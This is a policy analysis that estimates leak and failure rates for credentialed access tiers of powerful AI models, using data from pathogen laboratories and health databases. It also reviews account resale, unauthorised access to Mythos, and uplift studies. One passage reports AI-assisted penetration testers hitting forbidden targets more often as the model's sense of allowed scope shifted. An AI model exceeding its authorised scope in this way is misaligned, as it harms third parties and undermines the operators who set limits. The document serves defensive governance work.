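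A credentialed tier should be harder to get into than an ordinary account is to open. A reseller would struggle to find 20,000 different people who each have a valid passport and a security key. But an attacker who needs just one account could borrow it from an approved user, or set up a company in Europe with a local director and hide who owns it. The company would pass the location and nationality tests, and would fail the ownership test only if the provider discovered the real owner.

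Some of the weak points Anthropic found are similar to those of a vetted tier. The resellers most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, start-ups and security research, and Anthropic has since tightened verification for all three. These programmes make access easier for people who can't show the resources or track record of a large company, and impostors can use the same concessions.

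## Measured failure and leak rates

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for Anthropic's regional bar, but published data on older systems is enough to calculate some rates. A leak rate is the number of known cases in which controlled data, material or access reached unapproved people, divided by a stated number of users, projects or years. Some of the figures below are only loosely related to leak rates, because they count incidents such as a laboratory losing track of a tube or a researcher breaking a rule, which can happen without anything reaching an outsider.

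| System and event | Known cases | Out of | Period | Rate | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents: thefts | 0 | 8,902 approved people | 2024 | 0 | Laboratories' reports and inspections |
| Select agents: losses | 9 (one recovered, eight put down to record-keeping) | 8,902 approved people | 2024 | 0.10% | Laboratories' reports and inspections |
| Select agents: releases at registered entities | 83 | 8,902 approved people | 2024 | 0.93% | Laboratories' reports |
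| Select agents: releases at unregistered laboratories | 190 | No count of staff | 2024 | Unknown | Laboratories' reports |
| UK Biobank: takedown notices for data on GitHub | 170 developers | 28,582 researchers | Notices counted by April 2026 | About 0.6% | UK Biobank's searches |
| UK Biobank: volunteers' records offered for sale | 3 listings | More than 4,000 projects | 2012 to April 2026 | Under 0.08% | A tip, then UK Biobank's search of the same website |
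| dbGaP: violations of the data policy | 38 | 42,292 approved requests | 2007 to July 2018 | 0.09% | Reports to NIH and NIH's own checks |

Readers can't use these percentages to rank the systems from safest to leakiest. The two rates near 0.1%, for lost pathogens and dbGaP violations, are similar only by coincidence.

### Thefts, losses and releases of select agents

The Federal Select Agent Program defines a theft as the unauthorised taking of a select agent and a loss as a failure to account for one. A release is an incident that exposes someone at work or lets an agent escape its containment equipment. Laboratories must report a loss even if they later find the material.

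Most releases are safety accidents, such as a bite from an infected animal, a needle slip, a torn glove or a spilled tube. Releases at unregistered laboratories usually happen when staff handle a patient's sample on an open bench and only later discover that it contained a select agent. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program agreed that 42 of the 273 releases posed little or no risk of exposing anyone. After most of the others, employers provided check-ups, monitoring or preventive treatment to a total of 945 people, 876 of them at unregistered laboratories. Nobody fell ill in 2024. According to the programme's summary for 2023, one worker fell ill that year but didn't infect anyone else.

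Dividing all 273 releases by the 8,902 approved people gives a badly misleading failure rate of 3.1%. The releases include some from unregistered laboratories, whose staff aren't among the 8,902, and the FBI's check wasn't designed to identify people likely to cause accidents. Even the 0.93% rate for registered entities measures laboratory safety and is weak evidence about malice, because someone planning to steal a pathogen would want to avoid an accident that brought in the safety officer.

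Releases rose 54%, from 177 in 2021 to 273 in 2024. Laboratories' notifications of select agents identified in samples also rose 62%, from 917 to 1,484. Staff may therefore have been as careful as before but had a larger number of dangerous samples to handle.

Losses are more relevant to theft, since a stolen vial would first show up as a gap in the inventory. They have been fairly steady: the Federal Select Agent Program's 2021 report gives eight among 8,367 approved people, and there were eight among 8,599 in 2023. Across those two years and 2024, there was about one loss a year for every 1,000 approved people. The programme attributed all eight losses in 2023 to record-keeping. The FBI found no criminal intent in six of the 2021 cases and was still investigating the other two at the end of the year.

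The CDC, one of the two agencies that run the programme, released its congressional reports for earlier years in response to a freedom of information request (CDC 2017). The table groups those years with the three later ones.

| Years | Confirmed thefts | Losses reported | Losses confirmed after investigation | Releases reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2003 to 2006 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 46 |
| 2007 to 2010 | 0 | 64 | 1 | 607 |
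| 2011 to 2013 | 0 | 41 | 2 | 672 |
| 2014 and 2015 | 0 | 22 | 22 | 418 |
| 2021, 2023 and 2024 | 0 | 25 | No comparable figure | 665 |

The number of confirmed losses rose sharply in 2014 because officials changed how they counted them. Until then, they normally dropped a loss from the confirmed total once they had traced it to poor record-keeping. From 2014 they counted every failure to account for an agent, even if they knew the cause. Staff had thrown away six of that year's ten missing samples by mistake, and the other four were accounting errors, so the total would probably have been zero under the old method.

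The change affected the count of releases even more. Officials confirmed only 15 releases between 2003 and 2013, nearly all because a worker or an animal had become infected. In 2014 alone, 168 met the new definition. Combining the two series without accounting for the change would wrongly suggest that American laboratories had suddenly become far more dangerous.

Some losses have better explanations than others. The FBI traced one missing shipment to Belgium, where it had been incinerated. In three cases between 2003 and 2006, laboratories couldn't account for infected mice. Investigators believed that other mice had eaten them or that staff had mistakenly sterilised them with the bedding, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

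One of the two losses confirmed in 2013 was a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. The laboratory's police department and the FBI investigated at length and found no criminal intent. Their finding does not prove that nobody took the vial, because a careful thief might leave no evidence of intent. If one of the nine losses in 2024 was a theft, the theft rate that year was about 0.011% of approved people instead of zero.

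### What zero thefts can prove

A count of zero doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If one theft occurs per year on average, about 37% of years will have no thefts by chance.

When no thefts have been observed, the rule of three is a quick way to calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. Suppose each of *n* approved people independently has the same small probability *p* of stealing an agent in a given year. The chance of no thefts that year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*). The highest rate that would still produce no thefts at least 5% of the time is the one that makes this chance equal to 0.05. At that rate *np* is about 3, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

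With 8,902 people observed for a year each, the 95% upper bound on the theft rate is 3/8,902, or 0.034% a year. That is about one theft a year for every 3,000 approved people, or three across the programme. The most likely count is zero if laboratories notice every theft, but one year of data can't rule out a rate of two or three a year.

Pooling the 2021, 2023 and 2024 reports gives 25,868 person-years without a reported theft, which lowers the upper bound to 0.012%, or about one theft a year at the 2024 headcount. The reports to Congress add nearly 13 years without one. Over the total of about 16 years, the rule gives an upper bound of about 0.19 thefts a year for the whole programme, or one every five years. This calculation omits 2016 to 2020 and 2022, and it assumes that the risk stayed the same while Congress, the FBI and the laboratories changed their rules.

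The result also depends on the starting date. The count begins in February 2003, after the anthrax letters that led to the current system. If the Justice Department was right about who sent them, a count starting in 2001 would include at least one approved scientist who took a pathogen out of a laboratory. It's reasonable to leave the letters out when judging the present rules, but they belong in an estimate of how often laboratory insiders remove pathogens.

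The calculation also depends heavily on laboratories noticing every theft. They would probably notice a missing vial eventually, but they might never notice the loss of a trace amount, even though that is enough to grow a new stock. The pandemic made inspections less thorough in 2021, when only 19 of 206 took place entirely on site. An inspector on a video call can check the paperwork but has to rely on someone else to show them the right freezer.

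### Exposures per UK Biobank researcher

Luc Rocher counted 170 developers in GitHub takedown notices, equal to 0.59% of the 28,582 researchers whom UK Biobank emailed in April 2026. This percentage is only a rough indicator, since the developers and the researchers may be largely different people.

Posting on a discussion forum as Cynddl, Rocher wrote in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub* that UK Biobank sends legal notices only as a last resort, to GitHub users it can't identify and who probably never had approved access. *The latest (March 2026) Biobank mess (and consequences for everyone else)* (2026), by the campaign group medConfidential, similarly reports that UK Biobank admitted it had tried and failed to identify and contact the researcher in every case that led to a notice. It adds that some of these people may be known researchers who ignored UK Biobank's emails.

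If this is right, the 170 leave out researchers who took their data down when UK Biobank asked, which makes 0.6% too low as an estimate of the share of approved researchers who exposed data. The 170 may also include many people who were never among the 28,582, which would make the estimate too high. Nobody has published the overlap between the two groups, so it isn't clear which error is larger.

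A takedown notice doesn't prove that a file contained volunteers' records. Rocher found that about a quarter of the files were genetic, and that another large share were tables that "could contain" health records or other characteristics. Reading every file would show which ones did, but it would require downloading the material that UK Biobank wants people to delete.

The denominator is uncertain too. Rocher and Morley write that more than 22,000 researchers have used the data, and using that number would raise the rate to about 0.8%. Neither rate is annual. The notices accumulated over time, but the 28,582 were the people on UK Biobank's mailing list on one day, which excludes researchers who had already left and could also have exposed data.

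The rate is much lower when the sales are counted per project. UK Biobank confirmed volunteers' records in three listings, and more than 4,000 projects had received downloads by mid-2024, so fewer than 0.08% of projects are known to have led to a sale offer. Including newer projects would lower the rate further. The rate per registered researcher could even be zero, because the two people whom hospitals blamed had used someone else's login. But that rate would leave out borrowed accounts, which were reportedly the main way these leaks happened.

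Per-user rates also understate how much a single leak can expose. One seller advertised records on all 500,000 volunteers. Suppose each of 28,582 researchers independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a complete copy of the data. About 99.99% of them would keep the rules, but the expected number of leaks would be 2.9, with a 94% chance of at least one.

Rocher also knew of about 30 projects that UK Biobank had asked GitHub to delete but that were still available elsewhere online. That is about 15% of the 197 projects in the count, and it includes only the copies Rocher knew about.

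### Violations per dbGaP request

NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 38 violations among the 42,292 requests for dbGaP data that NIH had approved by 1 July 2018, or about one for every 1,100. NIH began sharing data under these rules in 2007, so it recorded three or four violations a year on average.

Some of the 38 violations in NIH's *Summary of Database of Genotype and Phenotype (dbGaP) Policy Compliance Violations* (2018) were not leaks, and some were errors by the institutions that supplied data rather than the people who received it. One institution submitted a dataset that still included data from a volunteer who had withdrawn from the study. By the time it discovered the mistake, 49 approved users had downloaded the dataset. NIH asked them to destroy their copies and any analyses based on them, and confirmed that they had.

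This was a failure because the volunteer had withdrawn consent, but the 49 users had done nothing wrong and nobody unapproved received the data. Stricter vetting of users would have made no difference. To calculate a leak rate, NIH would need to exclude cases like this from the numerator, which would bring the rate below 0.09%.

Counting by request also makes the rate look lower than counting by investigator. In NIH's more recent figures, 1,123 lead investigators made 4,430 requests a year, or about four each. If approved requests before 2018 followed the same pattern, 38 violations would be about 0.35% per investigator per year. The rate per person with access would be lower than that, since most investigators share the data with a team. These rates are all valid but measure different things, and a provider could easily choose the one that looks best.

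The count also predates the stricter computer security rules and the ban on certain countries that NIH introduced in 2025, so it may not describe the current system.

There is some reason to doubt how much misuse NIH could detect. *Opportunities Exist for the National Institutes of Health To Strengthen Controls*, a February 2019 audit by the inspector general of HHS, NIH's parent department, found that NIH had not considered the risk posed by foreign lead investigators when it gave them access. The auditors examined policies and interviewed staff to assess NIH's controls. That method can identify weak controls, but it can't measure how many people exploited them.

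### Correcting for failures that nobody noticed

Every rate in this section depends on how many failures someone detected. The relationship is simple:

observed failures = true failures × share detected

Dividing the observed number by the share detected gives an estimate of the true number. The table does this for the 38 dbGaP violations. Its last column applies the same correction to the upper bound on select-agent thefts in 2024.

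| Share detected | Estimated dbGaP violations | Share of approved requests | Upper bound on thefts in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38 | 0.09% | 3 |
| 50% | 76 | 0.18% | 6 |
| 10% | 380 | 0.90% | 30 |

If NIH detected only one violation in ten, it would have missed 342. For select agents, if only 10% of thefts were detected, an official count of zero would be compatible with as many as 30 thefts a year. That doesn't make 30 thefts likely, but the count would do little to rule them out, so a much lower estimate has to rest on other evidence, such as the absence of known attacks.

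Outside investigators have occasionally made it possible to estimate what share of failures a program detects. The Federal Select Agent Program knew of ten of the 21 cases of incompletely killed pathogens that the Government Accountability Office identified. It had therefore detected at most 48% of such cases, and less if the auditors also missed some. This share applies only to incomplete killing, and laboratories might be much better at noticing a missing vial or much worse at noticing a missing drop.

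UK Biobank's monitoring missed all three listings of volunteers' records, but the listings were on the same website, so this is closer to one missed search than to three independent failures. The monitoring might work quite well on GitHub, where UK Biobank searches every day, and hardly at all on a Chinese marketplace.

Because detection varies so much, a single correction for a whole system can mislead. Suppose 50 leaks are careless uploads to public websites and another 50 are private copies passed between colleagues. If the custodian finds 80% of the uploads and 2% of the private copies, it will know of 40 uploads and one private copy. It would then conclude that carelessness causes nearly all leaks, although half were private. The UK Biobank record is somewhat similar, with hundreds of known exposures on public websites and very few known private transfers. That pattern could reflect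 what researchers do or where people have looked.

Better detection can also make an improving system look worse. A custodian that detects 10% of 200 leaks will report 20. If it then cuts leaks to 100 and detects 50% of them, it will report 50. Something similar may have happened with select agents. Reported releases rose from about 12 a year between 2003 and 2006 to 250 in 2010, of which at least 153 came from unregistered laboratories. Laboratories had probably learned what they were supposed to report, since their work is unlikely to have become 20 times as dangerous.

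Comparing two independent searches can give a better estimate of how many exposed projects have been missed. Suppose UK Biobank finds 60 and an outside team finds 40, with 20 on both lists. UK Biobank found half of the outside team's cases, so it probably finds about half of all cases, which puts the true total at about 120. If both teams tend to find the same easy cases, the true total will be higher.

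Rocher's count can't serve as the second search, because it consists of notices that UK Biobank sent. It therefore covers only the exposures that UK Biobank found and tried to remove by legal means, not the ones it missed. A reader of Rocher's forum post claimed to have found another exposure within five minutes. The link may have led to code that merely used a date-of-birth column, and one find is too little to estimate a total, but a systematic search of the same kind would take little work.

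## What the record implies for AI tiers

Even a very low leak rate will probably produce a leak once enough people have access. Nobody has measured the rate for credentialed AI tiers, but rates from pathogen laboratories and health databases can at least show how quickly the risk grows as a tier gets bigger.

### A forecast by tier size

Suppose a tier has *N* users, and each of them independently has the same small chance *r* of causing a failure in a given year, either by misusing the model on purpose or by letting an outsider use it. By the same reasoning as for pathogen thefts:

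chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

There were no thefts of select agents in 2024, which puts an upper bound of 0.034% on the yearly theft rate per approved person. At that rate, a tier of 100 users has about a 3% chance of at least one failure a year, and a tier of 10,000 has about a 97% chance. The table also includes a lower rate, roughly the upper bound from 16 years without a confirmed theft, and a higher rate, roughly the yearly rate of dbGaP policy violations per lead investigator.

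| Users | *r* = 0.002% | *r* = 0.034% | *r* = 0.35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 3% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 29% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At the middle rate, the chance of a failure passes 50% at about 2,000 users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported OpenAI's plan in April for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, which would already be past that point.

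None of these columns is a prediction for an AI company. The 0.034% is an upper bound for pathogens, so the true rate there is probably lower. It isn't an upper bound for AI, because the people it covers had passed an FBI check and worked in secure laboratories. AI users could well fail more often, since lending a login is much easier than walking out with a vial.

Failures may not be independent either. Suppose the 10,000 users are split evenly among 100 organisations, and a failure at an organisation exposes all 100 of its accounts. If each organisation has a 0.034% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure in the tier drops from 97% to about 3%. The expected number of exposed accounts is still 3.4 a year, because each failure exposes 100 accounts.

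Some risks don't depend on the number of users, so a company can't remove them by admitting fewer people. If outsiders have a 5% chance each year of getting in through one of the AI company's own suppliers, the total risk for a 100-user tier rises from 3% to 8%. The risk for a 10,000-user tier barely changes because it was already so high.

The formula also leaves out how much harm a failure does. If *H* is the average harm per failure, the expected harm in a year is *N* × *r* × *H*. With *r* again at 0.034%, a tier of 100 users whose failures cost $100 million each has an expected loss of $3.4 million a year. So does a tier of 10,000 users whose failures cost $1 million each, even though its chance of a failure is about 30 times as high. A company that gives a weaker model to more people may therefore be taking no more risk than one that gives a stronger model to a few.

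*H* should include only the harm that the outsider could not have done with a public model. If a public model would have written the same exploit, the leak added little harm.

### Known failures of AI tiers

A handful of people in a private online forum got access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, and were still using it two weeks later, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Anthropic had approved none of them. The Next Web reported that an employee of one of Anthropic's contractors appeared to have helped them.

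Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, so outsiders very probably did use the model. The evidence that they did no harm is weaker, because only the unnamed person said they weren't using it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond a supplier's systems. It doesn't appear to have published what it found.

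The group didn't get in by applying, so better checks on the partner companies would not have prevented this. Anthropic's monitoring may have missed it. The company said it was investigating "a report", which suggests it could have learned of the problem from outside, as UK Biobank did with the Xianyu sale.

The tier was also larger than it looked. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, a security executive, who thought that thousands of people at about 40 partner companies probably had access and said of the leak, "It was bound to happen." Lindner also concluded that China must have got in already, but that is a guess, because the forum had a contact at a contractor and a foreign intelligence service may or may not have had one.

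One reported case allows only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. If 3,000 people had access from April to early December, one failure is about 0.05% per person per year, close to the upper bound for pathogen thefts. But with a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.3%. The figure of 3,000 people is also an assumption, and the contractor's employee may not have been one of those people. Still, the estimate gives no reason to think that AI tiers leak much less than the older systems.

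There is more evidence about ordinary AI accounts. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) describes criminals who hijack accounts and resell access. Kirk's employer, Okta, sells login security and so benefits from concern about this, but the resale itself is well attested. Tom's Hardware reports on a Chinese grey market in Claude accounts. For some of these accounts, someone other than the eventual user had reportedly passed Anthropic's photo ID and selfie checks.

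Neither report describes the sale of an account with access to Mythos or Daybreak Red. Those accounts are much scarcer, and security keys and employers' login systems make them harder to pass on. They would also be worth far more to a buyer. OpenAI forbids users of its government tier from reselling access or letting third parties use it, which gives the company grounds to act if it discovers a violation.

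A customer who posted about OpenAI's verification fault in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) had been using Daybreak Blue without trouble until losing access on 19 August. OpenAI's website then showed a message that it couldn't verify the customer's identity or that the account was ineligible. Either the new decision was a false refusal of a genuine defender or the original approval was a false acceptance, and an outsider can't tell which.

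### Where the analogy helps and where it breaks

An AI company has a better chance than NIH of stopping a theft partway through, because it can log every query and cut off access immediately. It could also measure how good its monitoring is by asking trusted staff to open 50 test accounts and imitate a particular kind of misuse. If its reviewers flagged 40 of them, they would be catching about 80% of misuse of that kind. UK Biobank can't easily run such a test on copies that researchers pass between themselves, which is why its true leak rate is so uncertain. The company's estimate could be too high, since staff might be poor at imitating a patient attacker, but it would still be better than having no estimate.

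Other differences make AI tiers riskier. The Federal Select Agent Program took two decades to reach about 8,900 approved people, while OpenAI planned for thousands within months. People who work with anthrax work in a particular room, where colleagues can notice that someone is upset or has come in at three in the morning, while an AI user may work alone at home. And nobody can take back advice that a user has already read.

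Pathogen laboratories have many more accidents than thefts, and the same may be true of AI tiers. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and paired them by skill. Only one person in each pair could use an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same practice network, and the rules put some machines off limits.

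The people with AI found more genuine flaws on more machines, but they also attacked forbidden targets much more often. Yu and colleagues found that the targets the model treated as allowed could change during a test, partly because of what the person told it. In a real job, a forbidden machine might belong to a hospital that shares a network with the client. An honest, correctly approved tester could still break into it. Checking the tester's identity wouldn't prevent this, so a company would have to monitor the work or restrict which addresses the model can reach.

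### How much a leaked account would help

A stolen vial of Ebola virus is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to handle it. An AI account could be more dangerous in that person's hands if the model supplies the missing skill. *H* therefore depends largely on how much skill the model supplies.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether LLMs help novices. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers switched off. Because the classifiers were off, the trial is closer to a permissive tier than to a public chatbot.

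Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. They did best at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of people without AI. They struggled more with assembling DNA, partly because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

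*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect on biology problems solved on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and on three of four tests they also beat experts who had no AI. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

The gap between the two studies probably comes mostly from the physical work. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but the novice still has to do it without contaminating them. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, notes that before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models' high scores on written tests didn't make novices competent in the laboratory that summer.

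But the models in that trial are well over a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that hindered participants. The trial also studied novices, whereas a leaked account could reach a trained biologist who can already handle cells and needs help only with the design. For that person, the computer-based results may be the better guide.

Zhang also reports that 90% of participants had little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite safeguards. A restricted tier protects very little if the public version answers the same questions, though much of that information may be harmless.

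The harm may not rise in proportion to the help AI gives an attacker, who also needs a motive, materials and luck. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. That forecast is about a world in which such models exist, so it can't be used to estimate the harm from one leaked account.

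In cybersecurity, an attacker can do nearly all the work on a computer, so fewer steps separate a good answer from real damage. In Yu and colleagues' practice network, the AI agent failed to break into any internal machine when it worked alone, but access to it helped more people reach internal machines. A leaked cyber account could therefore be most useful to someone who already has some skill. Yu's team chose the DeepSeek model behind the agent partly because it rarely refused such work, so a tool of this kind is already available without a credential.

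### How long a tier protects anything

A credentialed tier protects a capability only until attackers can get it elsewhere, such as from an open-weight model. In October 2026, Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months over the summer, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier, at roughly half the cost. Nobody was defending the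 simulated networks, so a real attack would be harder for both models. The two institutes used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between summer and October.

At the average gap of six to seven months, open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos Preview in October or early November 2026. They may have taken longer, because an average is a poor guide to a model that was far ahead when it came out. AISI saw an unusually large jump in ability with Mythos Preview and warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat it. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was still "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

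If a model needs protection for only six and a half months, the chance of at least one failure falls from 97% to 84% among 10,000 users, and from 29% to 17% among 1,000 users. A late failure also matters less than an early one, because it gives the outsider a shorter head start on the open-weight models. If a failure is equally likely at any point in the period, that head start averages a little over three months.

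The security newsletter Risky Business draws a stronger conclusion in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. It reads a June warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. Safeguards are unlikely to help once a model's weights are public. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

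This argument works well against restrictions on capabilities that open-weight models already have. If GLM-5.3 will write a certain kind of exploit, a company that refuses to write it for unverified users mainly inconveniences defenders who follow the rules. The argument works less well against restrictions on the newest models, because six months is long enough to fix many serious flaws, and a company can put each new model in the tier as older ones become less sensitive. OpenAI already sets its Daybreak rules model by model.

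But the delay helps only if the fixes reach users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned public security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The fixes were not yet in the version people had installed. A partner who uses a restricted model to find a flaw could therefore help attackers by publishing the fix before users have it.

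The calculation may be different for biology. AISI says its cyber results can't be applied to other fields. A software company can send out a patch overnight, whereas a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, manufacture and give to people, so six months helps biological defenders less. But the developer of a specialised biology model may be able to protect it for longer, because a rival would need the same data. Carter and Butchello warn that a skilled user with enough computing power can rebuild a model from its code and training data, so a developer who holds back only the weights may protect very little.

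### Three designs compared

The table compares three options: a small partner list, broad verified access, and graded access with institutional guarantors. The user numbers are assumptions, and the failure chances are based on the 0.034% rate from select agents.

| | Small partner list | Broad verified access | Graded access with guarantors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | Project Glasswing in April 2026 | Daybreak Blue | The proposal by Feldman and colleagues |
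| Assumed size | 3,000 people at about 50 companies | 10,000 people | 2,000 people at 200 institutions |
| Chance of at least one failure a year | 64% | 97% | 49% |
| Harm per failure | High, since members get the strongest model | Lower, if the company keeps its strongest model out | Depends on the level |
| Who vets the person | Mostly the employer | The AI company, or the employer for team accounts | The institution |
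| Who is left out | Almost everyone | People without accepted documents or in unsupported countries | People whom no institution will sponsor |
| Record so far | One reported breach | A verification fault and no published failure count | Untested for AI |

On these assumptions, the "small" list is more likely to fail than the guarantor scheme, because a list of 50 large companies can include many people. A company that wants the benefits of a small tier has to limit how many people can log in, as Anthropic now does in its two higher tiers.

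The main problem with a partner list is that it leaves most defenders without the tool. Security leaders made the same complaint about the June export order, iTnews reported in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The choice of partners can also look arbitrary. After the order, early testers such as Cisco and Dragos kept the preview version while the EU agency ENISA had no access, according to Constantin (2026), *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

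Supporters can reply that the partners' fixes protect everyone who uses their software. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, for example, that Mozilla used the preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox. This is a good argument for a list that lasts a few months and is made up mainly of companies with widely used software. It is much weaker for a list that includes banks, which mostly use the model to protect themselves, and it weakens further as open-weight models catch up with the partners' model.

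A company that gives broad access, to 10,000 users for example, should expect some failures every year unless its failure rate per user is far below the upper bound for pathogen thefts.

OpenAI has responded that small teams need help too. It has promised $10 million in credits for defenders. Early recipients include Socket and Semgrep, which look for weaknesses in the software that other programs depend on. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services.

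Whether the benefit to these defenders outweighs the failures depends on what the broad tier unlocks. If it offers little more than an attacker could get from an open-weight model, a leak does little extra harm, and the case for admitting many people is strong. Admitting that many would be reckless if the tier unlocked a model that can break into systems no public model can. OpenAI seems to accept this, since Daybreak Blue doesn't relax the safeguards on the company's newest models.

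UK Biobank's experience with the Chinese hospitals is a strong reason to doubt that guarantors will know what their people do. A university that wants access for its researchers also has an incentive to sign whatever form the provider requires.

Feldman and colleagues rely on both the institution and the AI company, which monitors use. UK Biobank's alerts came too late. The company could do better by blocking suspicious answers before the user receives them, though it wouldn't recognise every dangerous protein.

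Feldman and colleagues also address the concern about researchers with no institution. They argue that most biological designs are useless until someone tests them in a laboratory, so anyone who can make real use of the tool usually has an employer or collaborator who could sponsor them. That is probably true of most protein designers, but the argument applies poorly to cybersecurity, where a talented independent researcher needs only a laptop.

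The guarantor scheme therefore suits high-risk biology better than software. Biologists already work in institutions with safety committees, and a failure could do damage that nobody can fix. In cybersecurity, a company can begin with a short list of partners while the makers of widely used software fix the worst flaws, then widen access as open-weight models approach the same level. If it waits until those models have caught up, attackers will have the capability while many defenders are still applying for access.
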